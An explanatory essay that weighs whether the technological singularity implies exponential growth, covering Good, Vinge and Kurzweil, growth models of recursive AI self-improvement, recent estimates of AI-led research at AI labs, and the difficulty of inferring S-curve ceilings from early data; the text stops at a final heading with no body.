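# The technological singularity and exponential growth in AI: how the claim is tested against saturating curves

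## The singularity claim and the curves used to test it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. There are two versions of the idea. In the "intelligence explosion" version, machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. The "accelerating change" version holds that technology has been speeding up for a very long time and, if the trend continues, will eventually change too fast for ordinary humans to follow. To judge whether the singularity is near, people have looked for something they can count and tried to fit a curve to the counts.

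In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) plotted the running total of papers with "large language model" in their titles and abstracts on arXiv, the online archive where AI researchers post their work. They fitted an exponential curve, which grows at a constant percentage rate, to represent the singularity view, and a logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape and levels off, to represent how earlier technologies have spread. The logistic curve matched the data better. From this result and AI's history of three booms and two slumps, they conclude that AI development "cannot follow the exponential growth". They then model the field's history as a series of logistic waves and judge a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future.

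The inference is that no singularity is coming, because a coming singularity would make the count grow exponentially and the count instead follows an S-curve. Whether a coming singularity would make the count grow exponentially depends on what its proponents claimed, and their claims differed.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good gave the intelligence explosion its name. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" and human intelligence would fall far behind. Vinge (1993) quotes this central passage in *The Coming Technological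 Singularity*. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century.

In that passage, Good names a cause and a sequence of events but gives no growth rate or formula. To derive a curve from it, a reader has to assume how much harder each improvement is than the one before.

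Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, and he based his forecast mainly on its steady improvement. He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", and the result will be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Taken literally, the two phrases do not quite match, because growth is faster than exponential if every generation brings the same proportional gain and each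 takes less time than the last. Vinge was probably using "exponential" loosely.

Vinge accepted that a levelling curve could be evidence against a singularity. If the Singularity were not going to happen, he wrote, hardware performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would have failed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing the hardware. That period would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. The curve he proposed to watch, though, measures the performance of the machines, which is different from the number of papers about them. He also held that superhuman intelligence was "the essence of the Singularity", and that technical progress without it would bring only a glut of riches.

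Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is the writer most closely associated with accelerating change. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which the rate of change in evolutionary systems, including technology, tends to increase exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that progress compounds because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and that the twenty-first century would see on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The essay describes the Singularity as "a rupture in the fabric of human history". It also predicts that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain (which Kurzweil estimated at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second) around 2023, and that of the whole human race around 2049.

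The best-known date came four years later, when Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, put the event in 2045. He called it "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation as an extrapolation of the price of computation, combined with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. Kurzweil's book also predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the 2045 date. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes its prediction that "We will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045."

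The machine Good predicted was not built by the end of the twentieth century. Vinge's predicted period runs until 2030, and Kurzweil's date is nearly two decades away. None of the three derived a date from the number of AI systems or papers. Kurzweil did write about curves, however, and Jin and colleagues cite his book for the exponential.

### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its formula is y = y0 × exp(rt), where y0 is the starting value, r the growth rate and t the time, and the quantity doubles every 0.69/r or so. At 7% a year, that is about every ten years. On an ordinary chart the curve looks flat and then shoots up, but where it seems to bend depends on the chart's scale. On a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, exponential growth is a straight line. Kurzweil (2006),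 in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, illustrates this with the early internet, which grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, and ten years later from 10 million to 20, 40 and 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, though only a few thousand scientists noticed the earlier growth.

An exponential curve gets very large but has a finite value at every date. Kurzweil has consistently described the Singularity as finite growth. In a 2001 essay, he called it a nearly vertical phase of growth in which the rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". In 2006, he wrote that the metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outsider cannot see, and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant".

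Hyperbolic growth does reach infinity, at least mathematically. Its simplest formula is y = K/(T − t), where K is a constant and T is a fixed future date. With K = 100 and T = 2050, the value is 2 in 2000, 4 in 2025, 8 in mid-2037 and 16 in late 2043. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit in before 2050. At T the formula divides by zero, which mathematicians call a singularity. On an ordinary chart, the curve stays low for a long time and then rises almost vertically. On a logarithmic chart, it bends upward ever more steeply and goes vertical at T.

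A curve that bends upward on a logarithmic chart may be double exponential rather than hyperbolic. When Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, he expected a straight line but got an upward curve. The doubling time had shrunk from three years between 1910 and 1950, to two years between 1950 and 1966, to about one year by 2001. He called this double exponential growth because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such growth outruns any ordinary exponential but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil works through equations that do produce a finite-date singularity. He sets them aside because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the double exponential matches the data so far.

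So the writer whom Jin and colleagues cite for exponential growth thought that computing, at least, had grown faster than exponentially. In Jin and colleagues' own definition of the singularity, AI's speed of development grows "at an infinite exponential rate". This conflates an exponential curve, which never reaches infinity, with a curve that does.

The logistic is the most common saturating curve, meaning a curve that rises and then levels off towards a ceiling. It starts out like exponential growth and slows as it nears the ceiling. Its formula is y = L/(1 + exp(−(t − m)/w)), where L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. The midpoint m is the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling and rises fastest. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4 times the width w. On an ordinary chart the curve is a symmetric S. On a logarithmic chart it starts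 as a nearly straight line, then bends and goes flat.

### Running totals and yearly numbers

Jin and colleagues fitted their curves to a cumulative count, the running total of papers up to each date. An annual count gives only the papers added in each year. If the running total follows a logistic curve, it levels off at a ceiling, while the annual count rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. The table shows this for an invented field whose total follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 papers, a midpoint in year 6 and a width of one year.

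| Year | Running total | Added since the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | – |
| 2 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 | 47 | 29 |
| 4 | 119 | 72 |
| 5 | 269 | 150 |
| 6 | 500 | 231 |
| 7 | 731 | 231 |
| 8 | 881 | 150 |
| 9 | 953 | 72 |
| 10 | 982 | 29 |
| 11 | 993 | 11 |

The running total never falls, but the yearly additions rise to a peak around the midpoint and then fall symmetrically towards zero. This is because the slope of a logistic curve is (y/w) × (1 − y/L). While y is small, 1 − y/L is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential, but as y approaches L, that term approaches zero. Jin and colleagues read this slope as the speed, or "heat", of AI development.

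A logistic curve fitted to a running total of papers therefore implies that researchers will soon write fewer papers each year, and eventually hardly any. That is a much stronger claim than "growth is slowing down". If the field in the table had grown until year 6 and then produced 231 papers every year, its annual output would have stopped growing, but the running total would keep rising in a straight line with no ceiling. For the running total to grow exponentially, the yearly additions must grow exponentially too.

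In the early rows, the logistic curve is close to an exponential curve that starts from the same value and growth rate. Both are at 18 in year 2. In year 3 the exponential is at 49 and the logistic at 47, but by year 6 the exponential has reached 993 and the logistic 500.

### Scoring a fit

Jin and colleagues report R-squared for the two curves fitted to the language-model papers. This score compares a curve's errors with those of a flat line at the average of the data. To calculate it, one adds up the squared gaps between curve and data, divides by the same sum for the flat line, and subtracts the result from 1. A perfect fit scores 1, and a curve no better than the flat line scores 0. Running totals only go up, so almost any rising curve fits them much better than a flat line does. In Jin and colleagues' count of notable AI systems, even the exponential curve that they reject scores 0.945.

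R-squared also doesn't account for how many adjustable numbers a curve has. The basic exponential has two and the logistic has three. With a very high ceiling and a midpoint far in the future, a logistic is practically indistinguishable from an exponential over the span of the data. So if both curves have the same baseline, a properly run least-squares fit of a logistic will always do at least as well as an exponential on the same points. The logistic was therefore almost certain to score higher on the language-model papers, and only the size of the gap could be informative.

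The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is meant to correct for this by adding a penalty for each extra parameter. The version that Jin and colleagues use elsewhere in their study is N × ln(mean squared error) + 2k, for N data points and k parameters. Lower is better, and a gap of less than about 2 is close to a tie. With 16 yearly data points, an extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it cuts the mean squared error by at least about 12%. This form of the AIC assumes that the errors at different points are independent. Errors in running totals rarely are, because each total includes all the earlier ones, so AIC gaps between curves fitted to running totals tend to look more decisive than they are.

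Both scores are usually in-sample, meaning they test the curve on the same data the researcher used to fit it. An out-of-sample test uses data that the fit left out. For example, a researcher might fit both curves to the counts up to 2020, extend them to 2023, and check which came closer to the actual counts. This test is more relevant to forecasting, because an exponential and a logistic curve can agree closely over the past and diverge only later. Jin and colleagues' comparison on the language-model papers is in-sample.

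Their inference depends on whether the singularity view, in Good's version or Kurzweil's, implies an exponential curve, and whether it implies one for a count of papers. If it does, the inference also depends on whether anyone can tell an exponential from a logistic curve using data that end before the levelling-off.

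## Growth theory: which curve the singularity argument implies

Good's argument rests on feedback: each better machine speeds up the search for the next. To turn this into a curve, let A stand for the level of the technology. If a fixed group of people improves it and the technology gives them no help, A rises by the same amount every year. If it does help them, the yearly rise gets larger as A gets larger. The simplest equation that covers both situations is

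dA/dt = cA^p

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, c is a positive constant and p is the feedback exponent. A 1% rise in A changes the speed of improvement by about p per cent. With p = 0 there is no feedback at all. With p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, and with p = 2 it quadruples it. The exponent is a net figure: better tools push it up, while the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement pulls it down. Good's passage describes the first effect and leaves out the second.

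### Three cases

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is cA^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. If p equals 1, it stays at c forever and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate keeps climbing, and A becomes infinite at the date

t* = 1/((p − 1)cA0^(p−1))

where A0 is the starting level. The date comes from solving the equation, which gives A^(1−p) = A0^(1−p) − (p − 1)ct. With p above 1, the right-hand side shrinks steadily and hits zero at t*. The left-hand side is then 1 divided by a power of A, and it can only be zero if A is infinite.

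The table gives values for A0 = 1 and c = 0.1, so all three technologies start at the same level and at first grow by 10% a year.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after 5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| A after 10 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| First doubling takes | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5 years |
| Second doubling takes | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 2.5 years |
| Third doubling takes | 16.6 years | 6.9 years | 1.25 years |

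Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Doubling times therefore lengthen if the exponent p is below 1, stay fixed if it equals 1, and shrink if it is above 1.

Exponential growth needs p to be exactly 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this case a "knife-edge", because growth fizzles out if p is lower and accelerates by itself if p is higher. Good gave no reason to expect p to have exactly that value, and Vinge's "still-shorter time scale" needs p above 1. So the strong form of the feedback argument implies hyperbolic growth, and the exponential that Jin and colleagues tested is the boundary case.

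The boundary is hard to see in data. With p = 1.1 and the same starting values, A becomes infinite after 100 years, but after ten years it is at 2.87, against 2.72 for the exponential. A measurement error of 6% would be enough to hide the difference at that point. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) collects several curves in between that the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out. If the speed of improvement is A × (1 + log A), growth is only double exponential, but if the logarithm is squared, A reaches infinity at a finite date.

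Some economists reject any exponent above 1 because it produces an infinity in finite time. Hakenes and Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, hold that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time and cannot have started from zero at a finite date in the past. Only p = 1 satisfies both conditions. Sandberg replies that this assumes the equation must hold for all time, when a simple model may describe the present well and stop applying later. For example, von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960 and put the date at which it becomes infinite, Friday 13 November 2026, in their paper's title. The hyperbola fitted the historical figures well, but population has grown more slowly than it predicted since 1970. An infinity in a growth equation is best read as a sign that something the equation omits will dominate growth before that date.

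An exponent below 1 does not produce a saturating curve either. In the first column of the table, A equals (1 + 0.05t)², which reaches 36 after a century and 2,601 after a thousand years, and keeps growing without a ceiling. A logistic curve requires the additional assumption that progress has a ceiling, not only that it gets harder. Sandberg gives the example of a universe with a finite number of useful facts, where discovery slows to a halt as the undiscovered ones run out.

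### From the technology to a count

If a count of systems or papers stays proportional to A over the whole period, its doubling times match A's. The compilers must also apply the same standard throughout, and the average item must represent the same amount of technology in the last year as in the first.

Suppose instead that a list adds a new system only when that system has twice the capability of the previous best, and that capability doubles every year. After ten years, capability has grown 1,024-fold, but the list has only ten more entries. A straight line fits the running total of entries perfectly, so someone who fitted curves to the list would wrongly conclude that AI was not growing exponentially.

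A relationship of this kind may well exist in science. What Sandberg calls Rescher's law, after the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, holds that the cumulative number of first-rate findings rises with the logarithm of total research investment. If investment grows exponentially, first-rate findings then arrive at a steady rate, while second-rate findings may grow as fast as the investment. A count of all papers would look exponential, while a count of the important ones would look linear. To get the exponent p for the technology itself from either curve, someone would first have to work out how papers relate to the technology.

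### What each version predicts about the past

Sandberg's overview lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, from accelerating change to a crisis brought on by complexity. One is infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible. In an earlier essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky divided the field into three schools: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the "event horizon". He gave each a core claim and a strong claim, and argued that the core claims support one another while the strong ones conflict. For instance, extending today's computing trend to 2099 is inconsistent with an intelligence explosion, because progress should outpace the trend once smarter-than-human minds are driving it.

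Accelerating change is the school that can be tested by fitting a curve. Yudkowsky summarizes its strong claim as saying that technological change follows smooth curves, "typically exponential", so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. If so, the curve should already be visible, and a long record of slowing growth in technology would be evidence against the claim.

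Slowing growth in one technology would not contradict Kurzweil's theory, however. In his account, a particular method, such as shrinking transistors, gives exponential growth until its potential runs out, and then a new method takes over. His theory therefore predicts an S-curve for each method and an exponential only in the overall trend across them. Meyer and Vallee made a similar argument in 1975, according to Sandberg. They thought that growth in fields such as power and typesetting was probably hyperbolic overall and built from smaller logistic curves. Kurzweil would expect papers on large language models, the subject of Jin and colleagues' first comparison, to follow a saturating curve at some point anyway.

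Kurzweil's model of accelerating change is also close to the boundary. He assumes that knowledge speeds up technology and technology speeds up the growth of knowledge, each in simple proportion, which gives p = 1. He then adds computing resources that grow exponentially on their own, which turns the exponential into a double exponential. Sandberg points out that Kurzweil doesn't explain why these resources should grow at a steady rate regardless of how much people know. If greater knowledge also increased the resources, for example through a richer economy, knowledge would become infinite at a finite date under the same equations.

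An intelligence explosion is different because it has a threshold. Yudkowsky compares it to nuclear fission: the explosion begins when each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in all before the chain ends. At 0.99 it leads to a hundred, and above 1 the chain has no natural end. He adds that the path need not be a smooth exponential. Before the threshold, people do the research, and its pace depends on their number and funding.

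In the formal models that Sandberg reviews, growth changes sharply once machines begin to do the work of people. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published one in 1985 in which machines join the community of computer scientists and the price of computing power falls faster as that community grows. Counting from when machines reach roughly human ability, the community becomes infinite in four to five years at one level of spending on AI, in about 11 years at a tenth of that level, and in 21 to 22 years at a hundredth. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, computers at first complement human workers, because machines that could replace them cost too much. Once the price falls far enough, computers substitute for people and the economy doubles in months. In both models, data from before the change would show ordinary growth.

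Yudkowsky has suggested that machine intelligence could overtake human ability without accelerating. It could rise at a steady rate from a very low level, seeming to make little progress until it crosses the fairly narrow range of human ability. Sandberg models this rise as a straight line and concludes that historical data on the rate of change can probably neither support nor dispute the intelligence explosion or the event horizon.

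Burtsev (2026) asks whether people would at least notice AI crossing the threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a preprint from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences. He defines a "recursive reproduction number", similar to an epidemic's, as the boost that a gain in AI capability gives to later AI research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so his threshold is the same as p = 1, apart from the delay between cycles.

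The reproduction number can pass 1 without any visible change in the growth curve. Extra spending or computing power can make progress fast while the number is below 1, and a system just above 1 may at first seem to be making ordinary progress. The delay before an improvement returns as a better research tool also limits how fast growth can be. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a delay of six months, a small extra gain takes at least 3.6 years to double, however fast the research runs. Burtsev therefore argues that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that the feedback has become self-amplifying. He also shows that a group of laboratories can cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. If each of two laboratories has a number of 0.7 from its own work and passes on 0.4 to the other, the combined number is 1.1.

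An explosion may also end at a ceiling. If there is a limit to what a given research approach can achieve, progress gets harder without bound as AI nears it, and Burtsev's number falls back below 1. Growth would then roughly follow an S-curve. Yudkowsky also expected the ascent to stop at physical limits, but only after it had produced minds far more powerful than human ones. Physical limits on information are very loose. Sandberg puts the maximum for a one-kilogram, one-metre system at around 10^43 bits. Whether there will be a singularity therefore depends on how far the ceiling on capability lies above human ability. A logistic curve fitted to a count of papers doesn't measure this, because its ceiling is a number of papers.

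The event horizon claim, which Yudkowsky associates with Vinge, is that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. This is a claim about prediction, so it does not imply any growth curve.

Some writers define the singularity as the midpoint of a logistic curve, where change is fastest. Under this definition, one of Sandberg's nine, a good logistic fit would confirm the singularity. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, fitted such a curve to turning points in evolution and history. D. J. LePoire did the same for discoveries in physics and put the midpoint, and therefore the singularity in physics, in 1925. Yudkowsky objected that this definition has no argument behind it and no consequences, and that it gives no reason why the midpoint should matter.

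An exponential or logistic fit can therefore provide evidence about accelerating change, provided the count tracks technology in general and covers more than one method. It can date the midpoint for anyone who accepts the midpoint definition. It provides little evidence about an intelligence explosion unless the data come from a period when AI was already doing much of the research. Even then, the fit would not separate the feedback from the effects of growing staff, money and computing power.

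### Measuring the feedback

Economists have tried to estimate the feedback from research records. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the rate of improvement in industries and products with the number of researchers working on them. Research productivity, the rate of improvement per researcher, was falling sharply in almost every case they studied. In their best-known case, it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues read these results as evidence that, with the number of researchers held fixed, the exponent is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

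Chip density nevertheless doubled at a nearly constant rate for decades. If the equation includes research effort R, so that dA/dt = cRA^p, steady growth in R can produce exponential growth in A even when p is below 1. In the long run A grows 1/(1 − p) times as fast as R. With p = 0.5 and effort rising by 5% a year, the technology improves by 10% a year for as long as effort keeps growing at that rate. If effort stopped growing, the percentage rate of improvement would fall. The steady doubling of chip density is thus compatible with weak feedback and an expanding workforce, which is another reason not to infer p from a fitted curve.

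In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses falling research productivity to argue against an intelligence explosion. He says that researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain in machine intelligence should take more effort than the last, and a sustained acceleration would need some reason why this doesn't happen. In terms of the equation, he expects p to be too low for an intelligence explosion.

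The reply is that research effort may rise fast enough to offset the difficulty. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but software can be copied. Sandberg found that growth models generally give extremely rapid growth once people can copy "mental capital" easily. Suppose p = 0.5 with effort held fixed, and better AI makes effort itself rise in proportion to A^0.6. The two exponents add up to 1.1, so growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find at the same rate as before. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says the outcome depends on whether self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns. Thorstad's premise can be true without settling which is stronger, because Bloom and colleagues studied industries where people did the research.

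Effort could also grow through hardware. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between better AI software, better chip designs and greater chip production, and argues that the three together could drive an explosion even if software alone could not. Increasing chip production has the longest delays because it involves building factories.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of the feedback in the economy as a whole. In his model, growth eventually accelerates if information and computing can replace other inputs easily enough. He tested economic data for symptoms of this, such as faster productivity growth, and the results suggested that a singularity was not near. His data predate current AI systems, but newer figures don't obviously contradict him. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by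 Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But Cunningham and colleagues also show that AI progress could accelerate in the narrow skills needed to improve AI while the rest of the economy hardly changes, and tests like Nordhaus's would miss that.

#### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and eight other economists have made the most direct attempt to estimate the feedback for AI itself. They ask whether AI progress would speed up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed, that is, whether p is above 1. They call such a speedup a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it occurs if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

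The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when training a model of a given ability takes less computing power. It triples every year, according to a 2024 estimate. Research effort, measured by staff and computing power for experiments, has also roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.

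Another of the three is the response of capability to efficiency, with capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. Regressing models' scores on the logarithm of their training computation gives a value of about 6.5.

Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for the remaining number, the response of research effort to capability, so they worked out how large it would have to be. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. They compared this threshold with productivity gains at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four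 times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach 15% a point.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration, though the response seems to be getting stronger. This result depends on the inputs used. They also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. If research effort still triples, that figure raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to roughly 7% a point, which the same fourfold gain would exceed.

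The fourfold gain is very likely too high, however, as the economists themselves warn. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain is only about 4% a point. METR (2026) also found that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Faster engineers also do not speed up research by the same factor, since labour is only one input. "Below the threshold" is therefore the more likely reading, but the margin of error is wide. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

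An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Better algorithms may also need larger computers to be useful. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, once the algorithms have outpaced the available computing power, improving them further does not raise capability.

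#### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' own figures show AI doing far more of the research than at the start of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the running time of the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with some independence) with the hours its research staff work. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI computation a day. The agents' success rate on tasks researchers gave them, as measured by an AI classifier, rose from January to July, but a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a very small part of the agents' output.

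Anthropic has tried to measure the share of its AI research and development that AI leads. It examined internal records, including Slack messages, and graded the work from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. AI counts as leading at AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

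Neither company's figures give the exponent, because agent hours measure an input to research and a share of the work doesn't measure speed. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would take 74% as long as before and so go about 1.35 times as fast. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottlenecks. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking the code is now the bottleneck.

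The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives a rare outside measure of what AI agents add to research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work, but stressed that the figure was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. This fits the pattern modelled in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), in which agents make the easier improvements and leave the harder ones to people. One contest with a tiny model is weak evidence about research at the largest laboratories, but it measures results, while the companies' figures mostly measure activity.

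Anthropic has considered a scenario in which the exponential trends turn out to be S-curves, or shortages of energy and chips slow progress, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company thinks this is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. That is weak evidence, since a logistic curve also shows hardly any flattening in its early stages.

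## What saturating curves can and cannot reveal

A logistic curve hardly flattens in its early stages, and the reason lies in the equation behind it:

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y' is how fast y rises, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate while y is still small. The bracketed damping term is the share of the ceiling still unused.

To get from the equation to the curve, move everything containing y to one side, which gives dy/(y(1 − y/L)) = k dt. The left side splits into dy/y + dy/(L − y), and integrating both sides gives

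ln(y/(L − y)) = k(t − m)

where m is a constant. So the used part of the ceiling, divided by the unused part, grows exponentially at the rate k and never stops doing so. Solving for y gives y = L/(1 + exp(−k(t − m))), which is the logistic formula with a width of w = 1/k. At t = m the two parts are equal and y is at half its ceiling.

The meaning of the damping term, 1 − y/L, depends on what y measures. If y is the number of households with a telephone, the term is the share of eventual buyers that haven't bought one yet. If y is the performance of a method such as shrinking transistors, the term is the method's remaining room for improvement. If y is a running total of papers on a subject, the term would have to be the share of the eventual total that is still unwritten, which is much harder to relate to anything observable.

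The logistic curve also assumes linear damping, meaning that each additional unit lowers the percentage growth rate by the same amount. That makes sense if a product spreads through random contact between people who have it and people who don't, but there is no general reason why a technology should improve that way.

The Gompertz curve, y = L exp(−a exp(−bt)), is a common alternative in which the relative growth rate falls by the same percentage every year from the start. It rises fastest at about 37% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for a logistic curve. If the number of papers published per year in a field has just peaked, with 1,000 published in total, the field will end with 2,000 papers if it follows a logistic curve and about 2,700 if it follows a Gompertz curve.

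### Why early data hide the ceiling

Suppose a technology starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. The table compares an exponential curve and two logistic curves, with ceilings of 100 and 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 12 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 16 | 97 | 749 | 2,981 |

By year 4, the ceiling of 1,000 has lowered the value by 0.6% and the ceiling of 100 has lowered it by 6%. Someone who doesn't know the growth rate k can learn little even from the 6% difference, because a slightly slower exponential gives almost the same figures. An exponential with a growth rate of 0.485 stays within 1.5% of the curve with the ceiling of 100 for the first four years. By year 12, that exponential has reached 337, while the logistic curve has reached 80.

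In principle, three exact measurements determine a logistic curve, since it has three adjustable numbers. On the curve with the ceiling of 100, the values in years 0, 2 and 4 are 1, 2.672 and 6.945, which are enough to calculate the ceiling. But if the middle measurement is 1% too high, the calculation gives a ceiling of 60. If it is 1% too low, the result is about 350, and if it is 1.5% too low, the calculation gives no ceiling. More measurements would average out some of the error, but they wouldn't make the early damping any larger.

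In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) prove that for some families of S-curves (sigmoids), even perfect early data would not reveal the ceiling. They replace the logistic equation's damping term, 1 − y/L, with a general term H(y), which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling L. Each choice of H gives a different S-curve. In their example, H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then falls as 2 − 2y/L.

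Growth in this family is purely exponential up to the midpoint, so two curves with the same k and starting value but different ceilings are identical until the one with the lower ceiling reaches its midpoint. Even with unlimited error-free measurements from before that date, no one could tell them apart. With k = 0.5 and a starting value of 1, the curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 coincide until both reach 50, shortly before year 8. By year 12, the curve with the lower ceiling is at 98 and the other is at 403.

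Fitting a logistic curve would produce a ceiling, but only because the logistic formula assumes a particular damping term. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

The paper's example has a sharp corner that real processes probably lack, but the paper also gives a realistic reason why something similar could happen. The standard account of how a technology spreads divides users into innovators, early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards. Growth is fastest at the change from the early to the late majority. The early data come entirely from innovators and early adopters, and if these people behave differently from everyone else, their behaviour contains no information about the midpoint or the ceiling. In one of the paper's simulations, a disease spreads through two groups that make up 10% and 90% of a population. Two different combinations of immunity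 and incubation period produce the same curve for the first 18 days and very different curves after that.

These problems also affect exponential fits. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling, so early data that can't establish a ceiling can't rule one out either.

### The drifting midpoint

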